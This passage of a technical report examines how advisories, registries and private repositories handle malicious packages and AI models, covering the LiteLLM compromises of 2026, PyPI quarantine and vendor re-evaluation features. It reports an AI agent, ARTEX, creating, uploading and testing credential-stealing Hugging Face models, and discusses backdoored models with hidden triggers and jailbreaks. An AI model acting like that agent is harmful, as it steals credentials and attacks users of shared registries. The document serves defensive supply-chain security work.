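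Notices written for people can leave out details too. Schaumann (2026) posted the advisory to a public security mailing list on 25 March, but the subject line, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, named only one of the two malicious versions.

### Why a flawed model is harder to identify

PYSEC-2026-2 works because a version of a PyPI package is fairly stable. The files of a Hugging Face model can change under the same name, so an advisory that gives only the name could flag a clean revision or miss the flawed one a company holds.

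Listing commits is more precise, and the OSV format can express a range of them. However, commit identifiers don't show which commit came first, so the tool needs the repository's history to determine their order. A takedown may make that history unavailable just when companies need it. The advisory's author can avoid this problem by listing every affected commit and the hash of every affected file before the repository disappears.

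Hashes can't show whether an advisory applies to an altered copy. Converting a malicious pickle model to safetensors, for example, changes the file's hash. If the flaw was executable code in the pickle file, the conversion removes it and the old advisory should not apply. If the flaw was a hidden trigger in the weights, it probably survives and the advisory should still apply. A tool therefore needs a record of the type of flaw as well as the copy's origin.

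That origin is often missing. People rename models, compress them and upload them to other services, as happened with the copy of a malicious GGUF model that survived on Ollama. The Red Hat speaker at the CVE forum recommended *package URLs*, standard identifiers that combine a registry, a package name and optionally a version, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm` in PYSEC-2026-2. A package URL for a Hugging Face model can include a commit, but it connects a copy with its source only if whoever made the copy recorded that URL.

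Sometimes the flaw is in the program that loads the model, as with SGLang's handling of chat templates. The CVE rules call for a separate identifier for each program when there is a safe way to use the shared feature. A company can learn from an SGLang advisory that it needs to protect its servers, but a search for the names of the models on those servers would find nothing, even if one of them contained a template written to exploit the flaw.

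### Whether models should have CVE identifiers

The CVE Program has no rule excluding models. Its August 2026 rules forbid refusing an identifier solely because a product uses artificial intelligence, but they contain no separate test for models. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January 2025 that a working group was drafting the programme's position. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies releasing AI products, and Board minutes record its view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

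The general rules already bar identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, which probably rules out a model uploaded to deliver malware. They also exclude flaws planted for research or education, such as the language-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B. A legitimate product that attackers have altered may receive an identifier, so a hijacked model could qualify, as LiteLLM could have.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models in most cases. If a malicious pickle file runs code when a program loads it, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the format and the loading framework. If a user extracts training data or gets around a model's refusals, NVIDIA considers the model to be working as designed and expects the application to limit access or filter the output. NVIDIA points out that nearly every model is open to such attacks, so a CVE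 for one model would give its users little information they could act on.

This argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, but less so for a malicious file. The framework's developers may reasonably answer that pickle's ability to run code is well known and documented, and the CVE rules let them decline to treat well-known default settings as vulnerabilities. The malicious model could then have no identifier on either side, even though a company urgently needs to know which file to delete. A malware record like those for PyPI packages would suit this case better than a CVE.

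NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately trained to respond to a hidden trigger. The weights are then a specific object that others can test and track. Some learned flaws that nobody planted could be tested and tracked in the same way, if an input reliably produced the behaviour in one model and other models didn't share it.

In the meantime, companies can consult databases built from scans, such as Protect AI's Insights DB. These list a scanner's warnings about a particular model, sometimes with a code for the suspicious feature it found. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has confirmed harm, told the owner or identified the affected copies. What gets flagged also depends on the scanner. Of the 41 malicious Hugging Face models that Ali and Case found, the scanner ModelScan detected 29% and ModelAudit detected 93%.

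### Proposals for flaws in a model's behaviour

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader disclosure system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would have a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems and clear rules for testing those systems. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of harm and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. The system would also send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on models from several developers.

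This last part departs most from ordinary software disclosure, in which one supplier is usually responsible for both the flaw and the fix. A report about a jailbreak that works on ten models is useful to ten developers, but any of them could leak it before the others have responded. If no reliable fix exists, an embargo also has no natural end.

The volume of reports is another difficulty. The CVE forum's complaints about duplicate and poorly checked reports concern software bugs, which developers can usually reproduce. Flaws in a language model can be harder to confirm, because the model may give a harmful answer only once in fifty attempts. They can also be harder to recognise as duplicates, because two researchers may describe the same weakness with entirely different prompts. A standard form would help only if it required enough detail to repeat the test, including the exact model, its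 settings and how often the behaviour occurred.

Adoption has been partial. OpenAI encourages reports about the safety of its models, but directs them to separate channels and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of behaviour or content from its CVE policy. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers, as part of its response to the surge in software vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. This doesn't create a public record of flaws in the labs' own models. The CVE Program asks participating labs to consider whether each flaw matters in real installations, and not to assign identifiers to flaws that lack meaningful security relevance.

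A company that calls a hosted model can leave repairs to the provider, as long as the provider learns of the flaw. A company that has downloaded the weights has to act for itself, and would benefit most from a public record that lists the repository and commit, the input that produced the behaviour, and the derivative models testers also checked. Existing disclosure channels don't reliably produce such a record.

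### Reporting duties under EU law

Most disclosure customs are voluntary, but from 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires some reports from manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

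Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, which the Act defines to include those capable of introducing malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A hijacked release could trigger this duty even if nobody calls it a vulnerability. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act doesn't require a public record in a format such as OSV, so a manufacturer may comply fully without producing any data that a blocking tool can use.

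Companies that only use a flawed package internally have no reporting duty under these provisions, and neither do volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity. The Act places lighter duties on *open-source software stewards*, organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to projects intended for commercial use. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software, but they don't face fines. A business that builds a package into a product and sells it in the EU is a manufacturer and must report attacks on that product, even if volunteers wrote the vulnerable code. An open registry doesn't become a manufacturer just by hosting the package.

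## Withdrawal by the public registry

Once a registry accepts that an artifact is malicious or vulnerable, it can warn users, hide the artifact from ordinary installations, stop all downloads or delete the files. These measures have quite different effects on a company that has pinned the artifact, though news reports tend to call any of them "removal".

| Action | What an installer gets | Does a pinned version still install? | Can researchers get the files? | Is it reversible? |
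|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The usual files, perhaps with a message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yank (PyPI) | Another suitable release | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the project's owner |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | No files from the project | No | Not through pip | Yes, by an administrator |
| Disable (Hugging Face) | An error | No | Sometimes, from another service | Yes, by Hugging Face |
| Delete | No files from that release or project | No | Only from copies elsewhere | Rarely |

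The answers about pinned versions are for an installer that has to contact the registry. A cached copy can still be installed after any of these actions.

### Yanking, quarantine and deletion on PyPI

Project owners on PyPI can *yank* a release that turns out to be broken or vulnerable. pip then skips that release when choosing a version, but still installs it for developers who have pinned that exact version, so their existing builds keep working. PyPI considers yanking useful for accidental vulnerabilities and compatibility problems. It is a poor remedy for malware, because anyone who made a lock file during the attack would keep installing the malicious version.

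Administrators' main tool against malware used to be deleting the whole project from the database, and they often banned reuse of its name. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* describes these deletions as practically irrevocable, since rebuilding the records is slow and tricky and administrators reserve it for catastrophes. Deletion doesn't necessarily destroy the files. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has about 36 terabytes of files from deleted releases and abandoned uploads in cold storage, roughly equal to the size of its live package files.

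In 2024, PyPI introduced *quarantine*, a reversible status that an administrator can apply to a project. While a project is quarantined, PyPI doesn't offer its files to installers, and its owner can't change it. An administrator can later delete the project or clear it, and can quarantine it again if new evidence appears. Researchers can see that a project is quarantined, but they can't download its files with pip. PyPI considered a separate download service for approved researchers but dropped the idea because its system for checking their permissions was unfinished.

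The main weakness of this design is that quarantine covers every release of a project. PyPI considered quarantining single releases, but put it off because mature projects with one bad new release seemed too rare to justify the complexity. LiteLLM became such a project in March 2026. During the quarantine, a company's builds pinned to the clean version 1.82.6 would have failed unless it had a cached copy.

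### Status markers for installers and mirrors

PyPI used to show a project's status only on its web pages, where software could not easily read it. PEP 792, a Python standard, defines four statuses that installers and mirrors can read automatically:

- `active` is the default and brings no restrictions.
- `archived` means that the owner expects no more updates. PyPI refuses new uploads, but the existing files still install.
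- `quarantined` means that the project is generally unsafe to use. PyPI offers none of its files.
- `deprecated` means that the project is obsolete. Its owner can still upload files, and people can still install them.

PyPI supported all of these except `deprecated` when it introduced the markers. The standard encourages installers to show a warning when a project is quarantined. Such a project has nothing left to install, so without the warning a developer sees only a failed installation and may mistake it for an outage.

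A private repository could also read the marker and stop serving its cached copies. However, the marker applies to the whole project, and when PyPI introduced it, the marker did not include a reason. A server that relied on the marker alone in March could not have distinguished LiteLLM 1.82.6 from the malicious 1.82.7. Once administrators have deleted the bad releases and cleared the project, its status no longer shows that anything was wrong. A server that missed the quarantine may still hold a malicious copy and needs an advisory to identify it.

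### npm and Hugging Face

npm has no equivalent of yanking. A publisher can *deprecate* a version, which makes the installer print a message but doesn't prevent installation, or *unpublish* it under conditions that protect packages other people depend on. When npm's staff remove a malicious package, they usually leave a harmless placeholder under its name so that nobody else can take it. npm has also limited what a malicious package can do before anyone withdraws it. According to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, version 12 of the npm installer, released in July, skips a dependency's installation scripts unless the developer has approved them.

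Hugging Face can label a file "unsafe" and leave it available, or disable the repository. Disabling a repository blocks downloads of all its commits, including earlier, clean ones that users have pinned. The files may still be available for research. HiddenLayer examined repositories connected with an AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face and found that Hugging Face had sent all their files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription could still get them.

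### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build system installed the newest version of Trivy each time, without pinning a version or checking its hash. Attackers published a malicious Trivy release, which ran inside the build system and stole LiteLLM's credentials, including a token for publishing on PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* identifies the attackers as a group called TeamPCP.

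On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to a timeline from the security company Integrity360. The second release contained a `.pth` file that launched a new Python process whenever Python started. Each new process read the same file and launched another until the machine ran out of resources. This was apparently a mistake. It crashed a system at the company FutureSearch, which led researchers there to find the malware at 11:48.

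One of the researchers was working with Anthropic's model Claude. In the published transcript, Claude downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, confirmed that it contained the malicious file and recommended telling PyPI's security team immediately (quoted in Willison, 2026).

PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes after that. PyPI gives the total as 2 hours 32 minutes, with the extra minute presumably due to rounding. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the quarantine began at about 13:11.

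Other accounts disagree about how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, Snyk about three hours, and Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* about five and a half. PyPI runs the servers, so its figure is the most credible. Xygeni's figure is longer because it counts until PyPI deleted the two versions at around 16:00, after the quarantine had stopped ordinary installations. Xygeni also reports that the deleted files remained available to anyone with their direct addresses.

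The disagreement over timing matters to anyone checking old build logs, because LiteLLM's published scripts for finding builds that installed the malware search only until 12:44 UTC by default. By PyPI's timing, the releases were available for nearly half an hour after that. At the attack's average download rate, users would have downloaded them about 20,000 times in that period. In its notice, LiteLLM warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00, which is a safer limit for the search.

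People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the project had pinned the image's dependencies. LiteLLM paused releases and then published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

Months later, in August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malware may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. PyPI counted only about 119,000 downloads, so most of those pipelines can't have fetched the malware directly from PyPI. Some may have used cached copies, and others may have shared credentials with an infected machine.

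### How many installations were unpinned

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned, so they installed the newest version. It compared downloads of the malicious versions with the installations it would normally expect in the same period.

PyPI puts normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,490 to 1,980 a minute. The attack lasted 152 minutes, so normal traffic over that time would have been 226,000 to 302,000 installations. Dividing 119,000 by these figures gives 53% and 39%, close to PyPI's range.

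The result depends heavily on the figure for normal traffic. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, which would mean about 359,000 during the attack and an unpinned share of only 33%. Both calculations also assume average traffic throughout the period, although 24 March was a Tuesday and people build more software on weekdays.

Some of the 119,000 downloads were probably not installations, since mirrors and security scanners also fetch new releases. Excluding these downloads would lower the share. The estimate also provides little information about companies with private repositories, where one download can serve hundreds of developers.

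A range of 30% to 50% is therefore more defensible than PyPI's. Even at 30%, a very large number of machines would have run a malicious release within minutes of its upload, before any registry could realistically respond. PyPI recommends lock files and cooldowns for this reason.

### Telnyx and the automatic quarantine

The attackers also published malicious releases of telnyx, a Python package for using services from the communications company Telnyx. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the package 1 hour 57 minutes later, for a total of 3 hours 42 minutes.

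Reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered this quarantine automatically, without a decision by an administrator. Even so, the time to the first report and the time from that report to quarantine were both longer than for LiteLLM.

One explanation is that LiteLLM is extremely popular and its malware was crashing computers, so people noticed and reported it quickly. An automatic system removes the wait for an administrator, but it still can't act until enough people notice and report the malware. Two cases are too few to establish which method is faster in general, but they do show that automation doesn't guarantee a quick response.

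### LiteLLM 1.107.0, a separate compromise

On 21 October 2026 another malicious LiteLLM release, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI, but it had a different cause. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that a configuration file LiteLLM published by accident in May contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key.

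An attacker used the key on 10 October to enter the platform and steal a GitHub token that gave full control of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers, pointed the release system at a malicious repository, and used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Approval normally required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish more often.

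Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that this malware also ran when Python started, stole credentials and could load further code from a remote server. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC.

| | LiteLLM, March | Telnyx, March | LiteLLM, October |
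|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report, or to LiteLLM noticing (October) | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | about 1 h 20 min |
| From then until PyPI downloads stopped | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min | about 25 min |
| Total | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads | over 119,000 | no figure | about 49,000 |

The October response was 48 minutes faster than the one in March. Detection took about 80 minutes both times, so nearly all of the time saved came after somebody had noticed the problem.

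In the October incident, the release system also published malicious Docker images, and several tags that people use to get the newest or most stable version pointed to them. LiteLLM had to wake the employees with access to its Docker registry, so these images stayed available until 14:20, almost an hour after the PyPI release was withdrawn. A company that followed only PyPI's status could have kept downloading the same malware as a container image.

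*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz for the download figure. That is about 470 downloads a minute, compared with nearly 800 in March. The rate may be lower because more users pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, or because Wiz and PyPI count downloads differently. Martin also reports that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, less than three hours after PyPI downloads stopped.

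The two LiteLLM cases are a useful test of the warnings that PyPI (2026) added to its project pages in November. The warnings appear when a release's *provenance*, the record of where its files came from, is incomplete or inconsistent, or has changed or disappeared. They might expose an attacker who uses a stolen token to upload a file to a project that normally publishes through a verified build system. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's verified publishing only after the March attack, so there was probably no earlier provenance for the malicious files to contradict. In October the official release system built and signed the malware, so its provenance may have looked normal.

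### How fast Hugging Face acts

The fastest well-documented takedown on Hugging Face was of models built by an AI agent. The agent was ARTEX, a cyberattack system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, JFrog's *The Agent That Robbed Itself* (2026) concluded that the agent had created, uploaded and tested the malware from within one of its tasks. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

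On 24 November the agent published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of a working model. Fourteen seconds later it tested the program on its own machine. The program sent the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list to a public Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read them. The account then created nine malformed repositories, apparently to probe how software loads a model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). The agent published a second model, mistral-7b-utterance, five hours after the first.

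Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from a real victim. The takedown stopped downloads and should also prevent surviving copies from delivering stolen credentials, because the malware sent what it stole to the attacker's own Hugging Face repositories. The LiteLLM malware used outside domains, which PyPI could not disable.

Hugging Face took longer, up to two days, to remove the remote-control model in which Ali and Case found malware three days after its upload on 27 March 2026. Ali and Case found two more models much sooner. One, found within an hour of upload, already had 126 downloads, although some may have come from automated scanners. They found the other three hours after upload, and Hugging Face disabled it after they reported it.

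The Mir2k and timdedid models were offline within three days of the scan that found them. All these examples come from researchers who had strong evidence and contacted Hugging Face directly, so they probably show its best response times. An estimate of the typical removal time would also have to include reports from ordinary users and models that nobody reported.

The *Python Developer Tooling Handbook* reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. PyPI had one full-time safety engineer for this work, helped by volunteers and outside reporters. The times are measured from when a report arrives, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed the malware.

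None of the accounts of these Hugging Face takedowns mentions the company notifying people who had already downloaded a model. It would not know how to reach many of them, since anyone can download most public models without logging in. PyPI has the same problem, because pip installs its packages without a login. Users will probably have to learn of a takedown from an advisory, the news or their own tools.

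### The risk of automatic quarantine

Automatic quarantine lets a registry act while its administrators are asleep, but mistaken or dishonest reports could take down a package that thousands of companies need. PyPI averages about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, so an hour's mistaken quarantine could disrupt around 100,000 installations. An attacker might also use false reports to keep people from installing a security update.

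PyPI shows its malware-reporting button only to logged-in users, which *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains as a way to track reports and prevent abuse. Under an early proposal, PyPI would automatically quarantine a project after reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. Only one ordinary user's report would count, so fake accounts could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted reporter. The proposal also included an immediate alert to administrators. PyPI presented these rules as one possibility, and its account of the telnyx case does not give the threshold the working system used.

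PyPI's early experience with manual quarantine was encouraging. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and released only one, whose owner had broken PyPI's rules by including obfuscated code and corrected this after administrators contacted them. But administrators chose these projects themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an automatic system would be wrong.

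Requiring two reports gives less protection if both reporters rely on similar scanners. For example, two trusted reporters could have met the proposed threshold if they had believed the tools that flagged the harmless package gen_wrappers. PyPI could reduce this risk by requiring at least one reporter to show what the code does, as the FutureSearch researcher did for LiteLLM.

Even so, automatic quarantine seems worth the risk. The owner will usually notice a mistaken quarantine quickly because users complain that installations fail, and an administrator can reverse it within hours. Nobody can take back credentials once malware has stolen them. Raising the threshold for popular projects would protect them from false reports, but it would also slow the response where malware spreads fastest. Quarantining individual releases would be a better safeguard. It would have blocked LiteLLM 1.82.7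 and 1.82.8 while leaving 1.82.6 available, and a false report about a new release would no longer break builds that had pinned an older one.

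## Blocking copies already stored in a company's repository

PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM in March had no effect on private repositories that had already cached version 1.82.7. These repositories would keep serving the malicious release until an administrator deleted the file or the repository software blocked it. Sonatype, JFrog and Cloudsmith sell products that can block such files automatically, but the products differ in when they recheck stored files and what they do with a file that fails.

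### Checks at entry and re-evaluation afterwards

A *policy* is a rule that determines which findings lead to a warning, a block or a deletion. An *entry check* applies the company's policies to an artifact when somebody first requests it from the public registry. *Continuous re-evaluation* applies the policies again to artifacts already in the repository as new information about them arrives.

A repository may check a new package only after someone has downloaded it. Until June 2025, according to Cloudsmith's *Prevent Vulnerable Packages*, the company served the first download of a new package immediately and applied its policies only to later requests, so that developers wouldn't have to wait. It then began offering some customers an option to hold the first download until the scan and policy check finish. Without that option, one developer could receive a malicious package before the repository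 blocks it for everyone else.

JFrog's *Continuous Monitoring* describes re-evaluation in Xray, the scanner that works with Artifactory:

1. JFrog adds an advisory to its database, or changes an existing one, and the customer's Xray installation receives the update.
2. Xray searches its *component graph*, a record of what each stored artifact contains, and lists every artifact, build and container image that includes the affected component.
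3. Xray compares the updated findings with the policies that apply to those artifacts.
4. If a policy matches, Xray records a violation and carries out the policy's action, such as sending a notice, failing a build or blocking downloads.

Some other products can also delete the artifact at the last step.

The component graph, which Xray builds when it first scans an artifact, makes it practical to repeat this for every advisory. For the review-sorting service from the start of this report, the graph would link the attrs package to the container image that includes it. If someone later found a vulnerability in attrs, Xray could identify both the package and the image without opening either again.

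However, this kind of search finds only components that the first scan recorded and that an advisory names, so it could miss a model that the company fine-tuned from a malicious original and stored under a different name.

The last two steps also depend on how the company has set up Xray. An administrator has to write policies and connect them to repositories through a setting called a *watch*. Without these, Xray only updates its report on the affected artifact, so the file stays available.

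### Sonatype Firewall

Sonatype sells Repository Firewall as an add-on to Nexus Repository, its private repository software. Firewall evaluates each component (Sonatype's word for a package or model) when someone first requests it. If the component fails a blocking policy, Nexus quarantines it and refuses the download.

Sonatype's *Protection from Recent npm Malware Attacks* explains that Firewall quarantines only newly requested components. It *audits* components already in the repository, listing their policy violations without quarantining them. To remove stored malware, administrators have to use a separate function, the Automatic Malware Management task.

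In the Sonatype forum thread *Will Nexus Firewall only scan a component as it enters a proxy*, the user dotjem.com pointed out that people often discover malicious packages long after release, and concluded that a public registry might be safer than a company's own Nexus server. Sonatype confirmed that Firewall evaluates components only as they enter. For risks discovered later, it recommended Lifecycle, another Sonatype product, which identifies and monitors the applications that use a component.

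After a takedown, a Nexus server without the removal task can still give developers a malicious file that is no longer available from the public registry. Lifecycle identifies which applications need repair, which is also important, but it doesn't stop further downloads.

Sonatype's documentation is less clear about how long Firewall keeps checking components it has admitted. Sonatype's *Repository Results* says that automatic re-evaluation stops 14 days after the first request, to limit server load. Sonatype's *Automatic Quarantine Release* describes a nightly check that covers only components quarantined in the past two weeks and releases those that no longer violate a policy. Under either description, new evidence can release a quarantined component but doesn't quarantine one already admitted.

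An administrator can re-evaluate a whole repository by hand at any time. Sonatype recommends doing this sparingly, because it can slow down a large repository and delay new requests.

According to Sonatype's *Release Quarantined Components*, a component released from quarantine can't go back in, even if it later violates another policy, unless somebody first deletes it from the repository. An administrator who releases a package after a false alarm therefore can't count on Firewall to block it if researchers later find malware in it.

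### JFrog Xray and Curation

JFrog's Xray product re-checks stored artifacts whenever its database changes, which happens about once an hour for JFrog's hosted service and for company servers that synchronise online. A separate product, Curation, allows or blocks developers' requests for packages from public registries.

Until this year, Xray could also block downloads of cached copies. JFrog distinguishes *remote repositories*, which hold copies fetched from public registries, from *local repositories*, which hold files that the company uploads itself. In phases between April and November 2026, JFrog replaced Xray with Curation for blocking downloads from remote repositories. Xray still scans remote repositories and blocks downloads from local ones.

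JFrog's release notes give three reasons for the change. Xray can't scan a file until it has entered the cache, while Curation can use data about the package to block it beforehand. Xray recognises known malware, but Curation can also hold back very new releases that nobody has had time to examine. Finally, making downloads wait for scans caused timeouts and errors that developers couldn't understand.

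The first two reasons are good reasons to check new packages with Curation, but they barely apply to a copy already in the cache that researchers have identified as malicious. A company that relied on Xray to block such copies and doesn't have Curation loses that protection and keeps only the scans and notices. JFrog tells these customers to contact it immediately.

JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories* explains that Curation blocks stored copies only after an administrator turns on two settings. The first, "Enable Curation for Cached Packages", makes the feature available but doesn't block anything by itself. The second, "Enforce Policy on Cached Packages", must then be turned on in each policy that should apply to stored copies. An administrator who stops after the first setting could easily believe that the cache is protected.

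With both settings on, Curation checks each download request against the current policies, even if Artifactory already has the file, so it doesn't need to find every affected copy in advance. A copy nobody requests produces no alert, but Xray's search can find it. The two products therefore work best together.

The same settings let Curation compare a cached package's SHA-256 hash with the one in JFrog's catalogue. This can reveal that a file changed during download. If the catalogue has no hash for that version, the built-in rule skips the comparison.

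### Cloudsmith

Cloudsmith's customers can write policies as code in Rego, a language designed for such rules. According to Cloudsmith's *Policy as code*, the events that trigger a package's evaluation include its arrival, a change to a policy and new threat information that matches the package. As a fallback, Cloudsmith also evaluates any package it hasn't evaluated in the past 24 hours. If a policy matches, Cloudsmith can quarantine, delete or tag the package. Anyone who requests a quarantined package gets a "403 Forbidden" error.

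This makes Cloudsmith's policies more uniform than Sonatype's, because the same rule can quarantine a package on arrival or months later. How quickly Cloudsmith quarantines a stored package depends on the source of its vulnerability data. Cloudsmith's *Detect and prioritize new vulnerabilities faster with Continuous Security* advertises hourly checks of stored packages, but Trivy's vulnerability database, one of its main sources, refreshes every six hours. Cloudsmith could therefore take almost seven hours to detect an advisory that narrowly misses a refresh.

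Besides the rules on file formats and Hugging Face scan results mentioned earlier, Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* includes an example rule that quarantines a model because of its training data. Re-evaluation could make the scan rule especially useful, since a scanner may flag a model days after a company has cached it.

But this works only if Cloudsmith also fetches new scan results for models already in the cache, which neither *Policy as code* nor the post about Hugging Face describes. Without the new result, the daily evaluation would apply the rule to the old, clean one. To block a particular model quickly, a company could instead add the model's name to a policy, because editing a policy triggers an evaluation.

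One of Cloudsmith's example rules could also prevent a retroactive block. It makes any model from a trusted publisher available and then skips all remaining rules, including the one that reads scan results. If an attacker took over a trusted publisher's account, the scan rule would never apply to the malicious model. To fix this, the company would have to put the scan rule before the trusted-publisher rule and make it end the evaluation when it matches. If the company only changed the order, the trusted-publisher rule would still make the model available, because the last matching rule decides the package's state.

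### A model cached on Monday and flagged on Thursday

Suppose a developer downloads a model from Hugging Face at 10:00 on Monday. The model passes every check, and the company's private repository caches it. At 15:00 a build packs the weights into a container image, and a production server starts running the image an hour later.

At 09:00 on Thursday, researchers report that the model steals credentials, and Hugging Face disables it. In this example, all three vendors add the model to their databases at once, and the company has a policy against malicious models. At 11:00, another build starts on a machine with no copy of its own and requests the model from the private repository.

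| Design | What happens in the repository | Result of the 11:00 build |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype Firewall | The stored model stays available, though an audit may list it | Gets the model |
| Sonatype Firewall, if somebody has removed the stored model | Nexus has no copy and can't fetch another from Hugging Face | Fails |
| JFrog Xray without Curation | Xray finds the model by about 10:00 and sends a notice | Gets the model |
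| JFrog Xray and Curation, with both cache settings on | Xray sends the notice, and Curation refuses the download | Fails with a 403 error |
| Cloudsmith, if new threat information matches the model | Cloudsmith quarantines the stored copy | Fails with a 403 error |
| Cloudsmith, if the policy sees only Monday's scan result | The model stays available even after the daily evaluation | Gets the model |

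The developer's laptop still has Monday's copy, so a program on the laptop can load the model at any time under all three designs. If the developer deleted that copy and requested a new one, the result would be the same as for the build.

The production server also keeps running the model in every case, because none of these blocks affects a running process. Under JFrog's design, the company might be able to stop the image from spreading, because Xray can identify models inside container images and a policy on the local repository that holds the image could block further downloads.

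The table assumes that the new data has arrived by 11:00. A build at 09:30 might get the model even with every JFrog setting on. With hourly updates, the average wait is about 30 minutes, so a company that ran ten builds an hour could expect about five of them to fetch the model after the discovery. JFrog says it speeds up its updates during major incidents, which would reduce this number.

A developer whose build fails because of a blocked artifact may not learn why it was blocked. *XRAY* (Janardhana JL, 2022), a JFrog support article, shows the error message for an artifact that Xray has blocked because of a violation. The message cites "the download blocking policy configured in Xray" without naming a flaw, and the message for an artifact that Xray hasn't scanned yet has the same wording. A developer could reasonably mistake a malware block for a slow scan and try again, or copy the file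 from a colleague's laptop. JFrog can send the details by email or Slack, but an administrator has to set this up.

### Which functions cover models

The example also assumes that the vendor's database can flag a model. Functions that work for packages often don't work for models.

| Function | Packages | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype Firewall, quarantine at entry | Yes | Yes, from Hugging Face |
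| Sonatype, removal of stored malware | Yes, in the instructions for npm | Not mentioned in those instructions |
| JFrog Xray, re-check for malware | Yes | Hugging Face models only |
| JFrog Xray, re-check for CVEs | Yes | No |
| JFrog Curation, refusal of cached copies | Yes | Yes, from Hugging Face |
| Cloudsmith, hourly vulnerability check | Formats that its vulnerability scanner supports | Not mentioned in the announcement |
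| Cloudsmith, policies as code | Yes | Yes, including Hugging Face scan results |

Sonatype's *Securely Manage Hugging Face AI Models* describes Firewall's model protection as a way to keep malicious models from entering development, so it is of little help with a model that someone flags later.

JFrog's *ML Models* says that Xray can detect malicious Hugging Face models but can only identify the format of "generic" model files. If an engineer downloads a GGUF file through a web browser and uploads it to a general-purpose repository, it may appear in Xray's inventory without any check for malware. Xray also doesn't look for CVEs in models, so a CVE for a model with a hidden trigger might not lead to a block. JFrog's reason, which is close to NVIDIA's position, is that models don't have traditional software vulnerabilities.

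JFrog scans public Hugging Face models every few hours for code that runs when a program loads them. The Mir2k models might have passed such a scan, but JFrog also adds findings from other sources to its database, so it could still have flagged the models once Düzgün reported them.

A company can also block a model by name, even if no scanner has flagged it. According to JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI*, this requires an Xray policy for local repositories and a Curation policy for remote ones, and both affect only future downloads. Curation also needs a suitable source, and JFrog's *Supported Technologies* lists Hugging Face's main address. Blocking by name is probably the most realistic option for a flaw a model learned in training, because none of the functions in the table tests how a model behaves.

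### Copies that re-evaluation misses

Xray can re-check an artifact only if it has *indexed* it, meaning it has scanned the artifact and added its contents to the component graph. Cohen and Zohar (2023) explain in *XRAY*, another JFrog support article, that turning on indexing doesn't cover files already in the repository. An administrator has to index these separately. This is a heavy operation for a large repository, and they recommend doing it in stages.

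Scan data also expires. JFrog's *Set a Retention Period for Xray Indexed Resources* gives a default of 90 days for artifacts in indexed repositories and 15 days for builds. Each download of an artifact restarts its 90 days. If a company downloads a model in January, packs it into an image and never requests it again, Xray will have no scan data for the repository's copy by May. If researchers find malware in the model in June, Xray won't send a notice about that copy, although the file is still there and a server may be running it.

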